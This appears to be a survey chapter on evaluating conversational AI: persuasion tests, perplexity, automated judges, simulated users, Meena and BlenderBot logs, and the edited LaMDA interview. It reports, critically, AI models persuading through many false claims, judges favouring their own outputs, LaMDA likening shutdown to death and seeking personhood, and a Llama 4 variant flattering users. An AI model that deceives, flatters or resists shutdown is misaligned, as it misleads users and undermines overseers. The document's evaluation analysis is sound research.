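Whether the full-speed result is fair depends on the claim. A charity deciding whether to use the model cares about its performance at normal speed, but the slowed version is the better test of whether the model chooses better arguments than a debater.

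The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed, and across the groups the number of claims correlated closely with the change in opinion. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up. A model could therefore score very well on persuasion by making many false claims quickly, so a tester should report the accuracy of its claims alongside the change in opinion.

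Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and code, so anyone can recalculate the results, but they published only 24 of the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, does not let researchers share the rest, partly because the transcripts often contain personal data and partly because developers could use them to train more persuasive models. Readers therefore have to rely on the researchers' own count of claims.

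### Choosing between the three designs

| | Imitation test | Patient actors | Persuasion experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | Low. People rarely chat in order to unmask a machine. | Medium. The task is real, but the illness is not, and physicians seldom work by live text chat. | Fairly high. The opinions and money are real, but researchers paid people to take part and the most anyone could give was £1. |
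| **Cost** | Low. The online workers cost about $2,200. | High. The study needed 20 physicians, 20 actors and 33 specialists for 318 consultations. | High. Participants' time in conversation cost roughly £50,000, before the experts' pay. |
| **Blinding** | The test measures whether blinding holds. | Nobody told the actors or specialists who was who, but AMIE's longer replies were a clue. | Nobody told participants, but the AI's speed was a strong clue. |
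| **Dependence on the developer** | Low. The researchers used public services. | High. Google built the system and ran the study. | Low. The researchers used public services. |

The costs are estimates based on pay rates and session lengths. The last row reflects who could use the models more than it reflects the designs. University researchers could run AMIE's examination if Google let them connect to the system, and the other two designs would need similar help to work on an unreleased model. The developer would not need to choose the participants, see the conversations or calculate the results.

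For an open-ended model, the harder problem is finding enough outcomes to test. Each of these tests covers one purpose, and a model that is good at raising money may be bad at calming a quarrel. Some of the 16 kinds of conversation in Doğruöz and Skantze's study have a natural outcome. If a model gives someone instructions for lentil soup, a tester can check whether the person can make it. If two partners plan a trip, the tester can check whether the plan fits their original dates and budget. Gossip, joking and recapping the day have no such outcome, so testers still have to ask people what they thought of those conversations.

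## Automated judges and simulated users

Most of the tests described so far need people to talk with the model or judge what it wrote, which is slow and expensive. Developers who change a model every day want scores that a computer can produce, and they often publish those scores too.

### Perplexity

One such number is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text that people wrote. The developer takes human conversations that the model did not see in training, has the model predict them one token at a time, and notes the probability it gave to each token that really came next. For a text of N tokens,

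perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens))

where the sum covers all N tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena, which differed in size, architecture and length of training, and compared each one's perplexity with its SSA, the score for sensible and specific replies. A linear fit to perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA in live conversations (R² = 0.93) and 94% in the static evaluation. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2. Google concluded that a human-level SSA might be within reach if it could lower perplexity further, though it was unsure whether the trend would continue.

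All those versions had learned from the same data and chose their replies in the same way. The link between perplexity and score weakens when either of these changes. Google's full version of Meena differed from the basic one only in how it selected replies, so its perplexity was the same, but it scored seven points higher.

Facebook's BlenderBot is the best-known counterexample. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) reported a perplexity on Reddit discussions of 12.2 for the version with 9.4 billion parameters and 13.3 for the one with 2.7 billion. The larger version still had lower perplexity after further training on dialogue. Yet judges comparing conversations found the smaller version more engaging than Meena 75% of the time, and the larger one only 67%. In a direct comparison, the smaller version won 56% to 44%. That margin is narrow,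 so the safest reading is that lower perplexity brought no visible benefit.

The minimum reply length mattered far more. Without it, the smaller version only tied with Meena, at 50%. The rule changes only what the model writes, so it has no effect on perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts what people wrote.

Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* that perplexities from different models may not be comparable, because each model has its own vocabulary of tokens. Suppose two models both give the word "snowball" a probability of one in a hundred. If one model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 100, but if the other splits it into "snow" and "ball" and gives each piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10.

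An outsider cannot calculate perplexity from a model's replies alone, because the calculation requires token probabilities. Conversation logs do not contain these, and many services withhold them. For an unreleased model, perplexity has to be reported by the developer or by someone with grey-box access (access to some of the model's internals, such as token probabilities).

### How an automated judge works

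An automated judge, a language model that scores or compares another model's conversations, needs only the text. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, published a complete set of instructions for one. The procedure is simple:

1. The evaluator writes a prompt that names each quality, defines it and says which marks are possible. In this case the judge gives 0 or 1 for fluency, coherence and common sense, and 1 to 5 for the whole dialogue.
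2. Examples show what counts as a fault. A speaker who says they are flying to London for the first time, and later that they have been there before, is incoherent.
3. The prompt ends with the conversation and a template for the answer, so that a program can read off the marks.
4. The program repeats this for every conversation and averages the results.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes judges that score one answer from judges that compare two. Either kind can receive a correct answer for reference. This helps them judge maths, where GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. A reference is little help with small talk, which has no correct answer.

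### How well judges agree with people

MT-Bench, the test that made automated judges popular, consists of 80 two-part questions. In one, the model is asked to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then to rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on which answer was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Their result was for answers to requests, in conversations of at most two turns.

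Open-ended dialogue was harder for automated judges. Mendonça and colleagues had three experts and several automated judges rate 100 short dialogues written by GPT-3.5. The experts found no fluency errors, so a judge could score almost perfectly on fluency by approving everything. The judges' ratings correlated with the experts' at no more than 0.27 on coherence and 0.43 on common sense. Each expert's ratings correlated at about 0.7 with the average of all three experts, but this figure is inflated because the average includes the expert's own ratings. Judges had looked better in earlier tests because those tests used weak chatbots, whose mistakes were easy to spot.

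Those judges are now out of date. More recent studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on what the judge has to decide. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) gave judges a written rubric for each spoken conversation. Gholami and colleagues had a judge decide whether a model had completed a user's request, and separately rate the dialogue on five aspects of quality. *ES-MemEval* (2026) tested emotional support, using one model that read the whole history of a relationship and a version that looked up relevant parts. The table gives the kappa between judge and people:

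| What the judge decided | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply met written criteria | *Audio MultiChallenge* | 0.77 to 0.87, depending on the judge |
| Whether the model completed the request | Gholami and colleagues | 0.68 |
| How good the dialogue was | Gholami and colleagues | 0.53 |
| How good the emotional support was, whole history | *ES-MemEval* | 0.57 |
| How good the emotional support was, looked-up parts | *ES-MemEval* | 0.19 |

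The last kappa is less bad than it looks, because the judge and people gave exactly the same mark 87% of the time, compared with 70% for the other version. But people had given nearly everything high marks, so most of that agreement could have been chance. The low kappa means the judge had not shown it could pick out the few weaker conversations.

People are often no better at this. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) had pairs of people rate 12 practice interviews for medical students on naturalness, fluency and coherence. Their agreement with each other was close to zero on all three. The automated judge's naturalness scores had almost no correlation with theirs, but the human ratings were too inconsistent to serve as a standard. On a checklist of what the student should have done, the judge and people agreed closely for the simpler interviews.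 Twelve dialogues are too few to settle much, though the pattern is the same as in the table. This is a problem for anyone testing open-ended dialogue, because what they want to measure is closer to naturalness than to a checklist.

Agreement among judges is much easier to find. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, three judges gave the same verdict 94% of the time and ranked the models almost identically, although judges that agree may share a mistake. Their absolute scores still differed by as much as 8.7 points for one model, so a reader should not compare scores from different judges.

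### Order, length and self-preference

Judges that compare two replies tend to favour the one they see first. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and an early version of Claude only 24%. Order still affects verdicts in more recent studies. The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), some of them small, older models, kept their verdict after a swap in 65% of comparisons on average. Four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) compared two summaries without the option of a tie, and swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of their choices.

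The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same reply wins both times. Randomizing the order takes only one judgment per comparison and favors neither model, but picks based on position still add noise. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, and a judge follows people's preferences in 70% of comparisons and picks by position in the rest. With random order, A wins 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of the time, so the gap between the models looks smaller than it is.

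*AMEL* (2026) found that messages already in a judge's context shift its later verdicts, and it recommends judging each item on its own. An evaluator should therefore start a new context for each conversation.

A bias toward length is harder to identify because people also prefer longer replies. *PRIMEAPE* found that judges chose the longer reply in 65% of comparisons and people in 60%. Longer replies may contain more information, so only the difference of about five points suggests a bias. Zheng and colleagues separated length from content by taking answers with numbered lists and adding a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer but no more informative. Two of the three judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. Evaluators can correct for length as Arena does, with the same drawbacks.

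Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from itself or a related model, is the most awkward bias for a developer's report. A win rate alone cannot show it, since a model that prefers its own replies may be right that they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank medical conversations, including their own, and compared each model's ranking of its own conversation with the other judges' rankings of it. On average, models ranked their own conversations higher than the other judges did at every length from two to eight turns, and the effect did not steadily grow or shrink. One model's conversations got worse as the length changed, and its win rate in its own judgments fell from 73% to 30%, yet it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

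*PRIMEAPE* found self-preference of 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve pairings of judge and model, but *Hy-MultiTurn* found only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The kind of question may explain the difference. *PRIMEAPE* cites evidence that self-preference is stronger for subjective criteria such as tone than for easily verified ones, and *Hy-MultiTurn* mostly tests definite skills. If so, the bias should be largest in open-ended dialogue.

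*Audio MultiChallenge* barred the models under test from acting as judges. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions use what they remember, varied the order of the responses, hid which model wrote each one, used two judges, and checked separately whether either judge favoured its own model family. The last check is useful because a model's style is still visible when its name is hidden. When a company judges its unreleased model with another of its own models, the score is likely to be somewhat too high.

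### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a judge makes mistakes at a known rate, an evaluator can correct for them. Suppose the judge labels each reply good or bad, and people have labelled some of the same replies. Two numbers then describe the judge:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of replies people call good that the judge also calls good.
- **Specificity** is the share of replies people call bad that the judge also calls bad.

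The judge's "good" labels consist of the good replies it recognised and the bad ones it let through:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula dates from 1978 and is standard for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as their example. If this judge calls 60% of a model's replies good, then

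true rate = (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

The raw score was ten points too high, but the error depends on the true rate. This judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it, so it scores a model at 54% when the true rate is 40%, and at 84% when the true rate is 90%. It also shrinks every difference between models to 60% of its real size.

The correction adds uncertainty, because the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. If people label 100 good and 100 bad replies, the corrected 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Labelling 200 randomly chosen replies and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 7 points. Lee and colleagues found that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are at least about 85%,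 even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena's comparisons was good enough, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier test, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

They also treat human labels as correct. When people often disagree about a quality, some of the judge's apparent error is actually disagreement among people, and the formula cannot separate the two.

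Measuring the judge's errors on one model and reusing them for another saves labels but is more dangerous. Suppose 55% of model A's replies are good, and the evaluator finds that the judge accepts 90% of A's good replies and catches 70% of its bad ones. Model B is worse, with 50% good replies. The judge still accepts 90% of those, but B writes so smoothly that the judge catches only half of its bad replies. The judge therefore calls 70% of B's replies good, and the correction formula, applied with A's error rates, gives 67%. B appears to be 12 points better than A, although it is 5 points worse.

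In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data, on multiple-choice questions about biology. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For one judge, it was 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. The smaller it is, the more the formula magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Fiedler advises evaluators to measure and report the denominator separately for each model. For an unreleased model, people therefore have to label some of that model's own replies rather than rely on error rates from public models.

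### Self-chat and fixed partners

Automated judges replace human raters, but evaluation still requires a conversation partner for the model. The cheapest partner is the model itself. In self-chat, it writes both sides of a conversation, and people or an automated judge rate the result. Roller and colleagues used self-chat to choose between designs for BlenderBot, with about 140 human comparisons for each pair, and had people talk only with the finalists.

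Self-chat was right about the biggest decision, whether to set a minimum reply length. The version with a minimum won 83% of self-chat comparisons, and the same rule later turned a draw with Meena into a win. In self-chat, judges also preferred a model that picked its replies from a store of human-written ones to a small model that wrote its own, by 67% to 33%, but in conversations with people, the model that wrote its own replies won 71% to 29%. By then that model also had a minimum reply length, which Roller and colleagues think explains the change, so this is not clear evidence against self-chat.

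The method's weakness is that the partner has the same habits as the model under test. For example, a model that often talks about its dog is paired with a partner that readily continues the topic. Sato, Kishinami and colleagues (2022) note in *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* that systems also tend to repeat themselves when they talk with close copies.

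One alternative is to have every system talk with every other. Sato and colleagues object that nobody can include a system its developer has not released, and that whoever picks the systems can rig the result, for example by adding some so similar to a rival that the rival starts repeating itself. They propose using a fixed set of public partner systems instead. The developer of a closed model can run it against those partners and publish the score, and anyone else can run their own system against the same partners and compare scores.

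Sato and colleagues tried this with 11 systems and 24 partners, running 600 conversations for each pairing. A program scored every reply by how likely BlenderBot was to answer it with one of a list of negative remarks. The resulting ranking correlated with people's overall ratings at 0.85. The correlation was also 0.85 when every system talked with every other, and 0.77 for self-chat. With only 11 systems, the advantage over self-chat could be due to chance.

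A better argument for the method is that varied partners expose different faults. One system chatted sensibly about its job with a good partner, but when a poor partner kept asking where it worked, it said its company was in the Midwest and then, one reply later, in Los Angeles. Today's models would need harder partners than these, and open-weight models would suit the purpose because they stay the same. The developer of a closed model would still run the test itself, so readers would have to trust that it had published every run.

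### Simulated users

Unlike a fixed partner, which just chats, a simulated user plays a particular person, usually through a language model that has been told who that person is and what they want. Laban and colleagues used one to reveal the facts of a task bit by bit. Simulated users can hold thousands of conversations overnight, but the results carry over to people only if the simulated users behave like them. As late as September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) called direct comparisons between simulated users and people scarce. One of the few is SimulatorArena (2025), which, according to *MirrorBench* (2026), found that simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and for writing documents.

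The most thorough comparison so far is less encouraging. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. GPT-5.2 was always the assistant. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, reaching 77.8% with some.

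Differences in how people and simulated customers write may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. People were polite in 15% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49%. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained that it was ridiculous, while simulated customers politely tried another approach. Doing well with simulated customers therefore doesn't show that an assistant can handle vague or irritated people.

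Simulated users are hard to make realistic. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told one model how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people did no better. Assistants succeeded less often with these models than with people, apparently because the models struggled to follow the task description.

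Simulated users also give generous ratings after a conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall quality higher by 18%, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one, could not replace asking people either, because participants thought the assistant had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the check counted as failures. Later audits found errors in the benchmark, which may explain some of these disagreements.

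The error that simulated users introduce varies with the difficulty of the task and the dialect of the user, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks from the same benchmark. Simulated users made the assistant look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were the poorest stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a model could score well in simulation and still serve those users badly.

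Both studies are about customer service, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to open-ended social conversation. Revealing details such as an order number too early is not an issue in casual chat, but people who are chatting can get bored, change the subject or stop replying. A simulated user that stays patient and agreeable whatever the model writes will not show when a conversation has become dull.

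Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people hold a smaller set of the same conversations, covering each subject and both easy and hard cases. The evaluator should report whether the ranking of the models stays the same. A single unreleased model gives no ranking to check, so the evaluator would also have to test a few public models with both simulated users and people.

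## Testing a closed model from its published conversations

A human or automated judge needs only the text of a conversation, so outsiders can test a model they cannot run if its developer has published enough of its output. Google never released Meena, but it published logs of Meena's test conversations on GitHub, along with logs of other chatbots and of people talking with each other. Later in 2020, Facebook used these logs to compare Meena with its own chatbot, BlenderBot.

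### Facebook's comparison

Roller and colleagues could not put new questions to Meena, so they collected BlenderBot conversations that resembled Google's:

1. Paid online workers held 100 conversations with each version of BlenderBot. The worker typed "Hi!" and then chatted about anything for at least 14 turns.
2. A program checked the workers' messages for unsafe language, and the researchers dropped any conversation it flagged. They did not filter BlenderBot's replies.
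3. The researchers took every Meena conversation that Google had made public.
4. Judges read one BlenderBot conversation next to one Meena conversation, as in any ACUTE-Eval comparison. They chose the speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation (engagingness) or the one who sounded more human (humanness).

The version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters won 75% of the comparisons on engagingness and 65% on humanness. Luck alone would produce margins this wide less than 1% of the time. The table gives results for six of the nine versions. The last column shows how often judges found BlenderBot more engaging than the people in Google's human conversations.

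| Version of BlenderBot | More engaging than Meena | More human than Meena | More engaging than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| 9.4 billion parameters | 67% | 66% | 45% |
| 2.7 billion, trained to avoid overused phrases | 64% | 70% | 48% |
| 90 million parameters | 61% | 59% | 42% |
| 2.7 billion, trained only on Reddit | 53% | 56% | 36% |
| 2.7 billion, no minimum reply length | 50% | 46% | 21% |

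The 75% that Facebook advertised was the best of nine results on engagingness, so it may be a little too high.

### The LEGOEval repeat

A year later, Li, Arnold and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, and Columbia University repeated the comparison in *LEGOEval* (2021) to demonstrate a toolkit for running such tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In 114 judgements, BlenderBot won 72% on engagingness and 68% on humanness. Both figures are three points from Facebook's, a difference well within what chance would produce with so few judgements.

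Li, Arnold and colleagues used new judges but apparently reused old conversations. They collected 20 new conversations with the 90-million-parameter version of BlenderBot but report none for the version they compared with Meena, so they presumably used the logs that Facebook had released with its code. Their result is good evidence that other judges would read the same conversations in much the same way, but it can't show what would have happened if other people had talked with the chatbots. If Facebook's workers were unusually chatty, for example, both studies contain the same error. Anyone could have checked this for BlenderBot by collecting another 100 conversations, since Facebook had published the model, but only Google could have done so for Meena.

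### Reply length as an explanation

BlenderBot's lead depended on its 20-token minimum. Without this rule, it only tied with Meena on engagingness, and Meena was slightly ahead on humanness, though by a margin that luck could explain. These were the average lengths in tokens:

| Speaker | Speaker's replies | Partner's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Meena | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| BlenderBot without the minimum | 9.5 | 11.3 |
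| BlenderBot with the minimum | 21.3 | 16.3 |
| People talking with each other | 18.0 | 18.0 |

Without the minimum-length rule, BlenderBot's replies were about as long as Meena's, and judges had no preference between the two. The 75% therefore shows that people preferred BlenderBot as Facebook had set it up to Meena as Google had set it up, but it is poor evidence that BlenderBot had learned more about conversation than Meena. Facebook had also chosen the minimum length by asking judges the same engagingness question it later used in the comparison, whereas Google had tuned Meena to be sensible and specific. A minimum length might have helped Meena too, but only Google could have tried it.

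It is harder to tell whether the longer replies were better or only looked better. Some evidence suggests they were better. Workers wrote longer messages to BlenderBot when its replies were longer, although nobody had asked them to compare chatbots. Roller and colleagues take this as a sign of interest, because typing takes effort, but the workers may simply have been matching the length of its replies.

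Judges favored longer replies only up to a point. In Facebook's self-chat tests against a version with no minimum, a minimum reply length of 10 tokens won 68% of the time, 20 tokens won 83%, and 40 tokens won 82%. Long replies were also not enough by themselves, since the version trained only on Reddit, which seems to have had the same 20-token minimum, beat Meena just 53% of the time.

But Smith and colleagues' later test of the same rule suggests that the side-by-side format itself favours longer replies, which probably explains some of BlenderBot's lead over Meena.

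The Meena logs can't show how much reply length affected people's preferences between Meena and BlenderBot. An analyst would normally compare conversations with replies of similar length, but there would be hardly any such pairs because BlenderBot's replies had to be at least 20 tokens long and Meena's averaged about 10. Larger collections make this kind of analysis possible. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French-language arena, and measured how each feature of a reply was linked with votes while accounting for the others. Bold type and a varied vocabulary had the most stable links. But even a large set of votes can't show whether people were right to like a feature. *What Wins a Vote?* notes that an earlier study of Arena's votes could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

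### What Google left out

According to Roller and colleagues, Google had removed some toxic conversations from the public logs. They don't give the number, but it is possible to work out how much the missing conversations could matter. Suppose Google withheld a share w of the conversations, and Meena won 25% of comparisons based on the rest. Its win rate over all the conversations must then lie between these two values:

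lowest = 0.25 × (1 − w)

highest = 0.25 × (1 − w) + w

The lowest value is Meena's win rate if it had lost every comparison involving a withheld conversation, and the highest is its win rate if it had won them all. If Google withheld one conversation in ten, Meena's win rate would be between 22.5% and 32.5%. Even if judges had preferred Meena in every withheld conversation, Google would need to have withheld a third of all the conversations for Meena to reach a draw. Judges are unlikely to have preferred Meena so consistently in conversations that Google removed for being toxic.

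The gap matters much more for other questions, such as how often Meena was offensive. Nobody can estimate that from these logs, because Google removed the conversations that would show it. Adiwardana and colleagues also report that the full version of Meena ran with a classifier that discarded potentially toxic replies before the person saw them, so the logs show how Meena and its filter behaved together.

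Accounts also differ on who talked with Meena. Google's paper describes them as crowd workers, but Roller and colleagues write that they were Google employees, who knew which chatbot they were talking to and typed things like "Hi Meena!". Employees might be gentler with their company's chatbot than strangers would be, or more eager to find its limits. According to Google's paper, the chatbot also opened each conversation with "Hi!", but in an example from the logs in the same paper, the person types it.

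Another difference is that Facebook's BlenderBot started each conversation with a randomly chosen two-sentence personality, and a third of them with a topic as well. Google's paper describes nothing similar for Meena. This probably made little difference, because in Facebook's tests the personality gave only a small advantage that could have been due to chance, and the topic gave none.

Outsiders could not repeat Google's measurement either. Roller and colleagues note that Google had not released the conversation openings from its static evaluation or the exact wording of the questions it asked raters. Anyone could judge whether the logged replies were sensible and specific, but a score that differed from Google's might only reflect different instructions to raters.

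### BlenderBot's near tie with people

Against Google's human conversations, BlenderBot lost by only 51% to 49%, while Meena lost by 72% to 28%. The three results fit together fairly well. BlenderBot won three comparisons with Meena for every one it lost, and Meena won 28 comparisons with people for every 72 it lost. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, BlenderBot's odds against people should then be

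3 × 28/72 ≈ 1.17

which is a win rate of about 54%, not far from the 49% that Facebook found.

Roller and colleagues denied that this was near-human conversation, although a developer could easily have presented it that way. They also explained why their own test had missed BlenderBot's faults.

One reason is that each judge read a single conversation. Over 100 conversations, BlenderBot used the phrase "do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human messages. It used "have any hobbies" 34 times, and people never did. A judge who sees the question about hobbies once will probably find it friendly, but a regular user would soon tire of it. Facebook trained one version to avoid such phrases, which cut "do you have" to 60, but judges found this version no more engaging. Anyone with a full set of logs can count phrases this way and find a fault that scores for single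 conversations would not show.

The conversations were also short and shallow. The researchers easily provoked BlenderBot into factual errors, but such errors were rare in the workers' chats. BlenderBot often changed the subject. It also tended to claim it had a dog if its partner had one, and it sometimes asked about pets after the person had already mentioned theirs. It could take in only 128 tokens of the conversation so far, which is fewer than four exchanges at its usual reply length.

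Roller and colleagues doubled the length, collecting 100 conversations of 28 turns. They compared the second halves with the shorter conversations and found no significant decline. They concluded that the conversations needed to be longer still, or that judges had to read each one as a whole, which is demanding for someone who took no part in it.

The result also depended on which people BlenderBot was compared with. Google's human conversations came from 21 volunteers inside the company, who each took part in nine or ten of the 100 on average. Roller and colleagues found these chats rich and engaging, perhaps because the volunteers were coworkers. When they used conversations between paid online workers instead, BlenderBot won 56% to 44%, though this margin could be due to chance. Google's volunteers beat the paid workers by the same margin. A claim that a model has reached "human level"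 is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer describes the humans it was compared with.

Google never released Meena, but outside researchers have since used its published logs for other purposes. Doğruöz and Skantze showed that nearly all of the conversations were small talk. Mehri and Eskenazi used the logs in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) to test automatic measures of conversation. Five workers rated each of 40 conversations with Meena, 44 with Mitsuku and 40 between people on qualities such as whether the speaker was informative or inquisitive. Four years later, Mendonça and colleagues still listed the collection among the standard test sets for automated judges.

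### The LaMDA transcript

Google's paper on Meena also includes a few conversations labeled as cherry-picked. In one, Meena claims that a cow went to Harvard to study "Bovine sciences" and that horses go to "Hayvard". The joke is good, but even a model that talks well in 2% of its conversations has an 87% chance of producing at least one good conversation in a hundred. Readers could look at the rest of the logs to see what was typical of Meena.

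They could not do this with LaMDA. The conversation that made it famous in June 2022 came from Lemoine (2022), in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, which he had first written as a confidential document for colleagues at Google. It presents a long interview in which LaMDA calls itself a person, describes its soul and compares being switched off to death. A note at the end explains how he and an unnamed collaborator put the interview together:

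- They merged nine conversations, four that Lemoine held on 28 March 2022 and five that the collaborator held two days later.
- They cut material to make the interview shorter, and sometimes changed the order of the exchanges.
- They reworded some of their own messages and marked these as edited.
- They did not reword LaMDA's replies, but they sometimes joined several into one where they had prompted it to "continue" or "go on".

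Lemoine did not know exactly which model he had talked to, because the interface showed only the name of a persona, "OG LaMDA".

The note in Lemoine's public version is much shorter. It says that the interview took place over several sessions and that the editors changed only their own messages, but omits that they also rearranged exchanges and joined replies. Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* described the fuller note after the Washington Post had obtained the internal document. That document also linked to the complete conversations, so colleagues with access to Google's logs could check Lemoine's editing, but the public could not.

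The editing matters because LaMDA seems to be one consistent character throughout the interview. Lemoine notes in his document that LaMDA's personas could vary from one conversation to the next, so some of this consistency may come from the editing. A reader can't use a merged transcript to judge whether a model stays consistent over a long conversation.

Leading questions are another problem. Near the start, Lemoine tells LaMDA that he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether this is true. LaMDA agrees. Later it claims to enjoy spending time with friends and family, which suggests that it was producing what a person might plausibly write rather than describing itself. Someone with access could have asked LaMDA whether it wanted people to know that it was *not* sentient. If it had agreed just as readily, its first answer would have been very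 weak evidence that it was sentient.

Google's reply was equally hard to check. A spokesman told Business Insider that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA, and that the company knew of nobody else who had made such claims. Prater (2022) reported in Fortune that Google also said there was "lots of evidence against" sentience and that LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews. Google was probably right about sentience, but outsiders could not see the evidence or the other conversations.

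Complete logs could have settled some narrow questions about LaMDA, though not whether it was sentient. Lemoine's document reports, for example, that LaMDA kept asking to be recognized as a person, sometimes without a prompt. A reader with all nine conversations could have counted these requests and looked at what came just before each one. On sentience, the document cites the philosopher John Searle's view that there is no formal framework for such questions.

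Loukides argued that the public learns more from failures than from successes, and contrasted LaMDA with OpenAI's GPT-3. Outsiders had used GPT-3 and seen its mistakes, and nobody was claiming that it was sentient.

### What a useful log release contains

A developer that won't release its model can still publish logs that outsiders can use. Such a release should contain:

- **Every conversation from the test, or a random sample.** With 100 randomly chosen conversations, a percentage will usually fall within about 10 points of its value for the whole set.
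- **The instructions.** Readers need the exact wording that partners and raters received. Without it, they cannot repeat the developer's measurement.
- **The settings.** These include the version of the model, any hidden instructions or personality, filters, and rules for choosing replies. BlenderBot's minimum length shows how much one rule can matter.
- **The exclusions.** The developer should give the number of conversations it removed and the reason for each. If it can't publish a toxic conversation, it can at least report that there was one.
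- **The partners.** Readers need to know whether they were employees, paid workers or ordinary users, how many there were, and whether they knew what they were talking to.

Readers also need reason to believe that a sample is random. The developer could number the conversations and publish a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. A later public event, such as a lottery draw, would then determine which conversations the developer releases, and readers could check them against the fingerprints. This would stop the developer from picking its favourites after the draw, but it could still run the whole test several times and fingerprint only the best batch.

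Several studies from 2025 and 2026 published conversations, with very different degrees of completeness:

| Study or release | Published conversations | Main limit for readers |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, 2025 | All of them | Five-minute games with a special purpose |
| LMArena's Llama 4 comparisons, 2025 | More than 2,000 | No stated rule for choosing them |
| AMIE with patient actors, 2025 | Two examples | Too few to show what was typical |
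| Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, 2026 | 24 of 18,978 | No way to recheck the count of claims |

Even LMArena's incomplete release revealed much more about what Meta had changed in the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick than that version's Arena rating did. LMArena put the comparisons in an online viewer, and *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how the experimental version differed from the public one. Scores near 1 mean a strong difference, and scores near 0 mean almost none. The experimental version was wordier (0.97), more enthusiastic (0.95) and more likely to compliment the user's question (0.92). The two versions hardly differed in how often they refused to answer.

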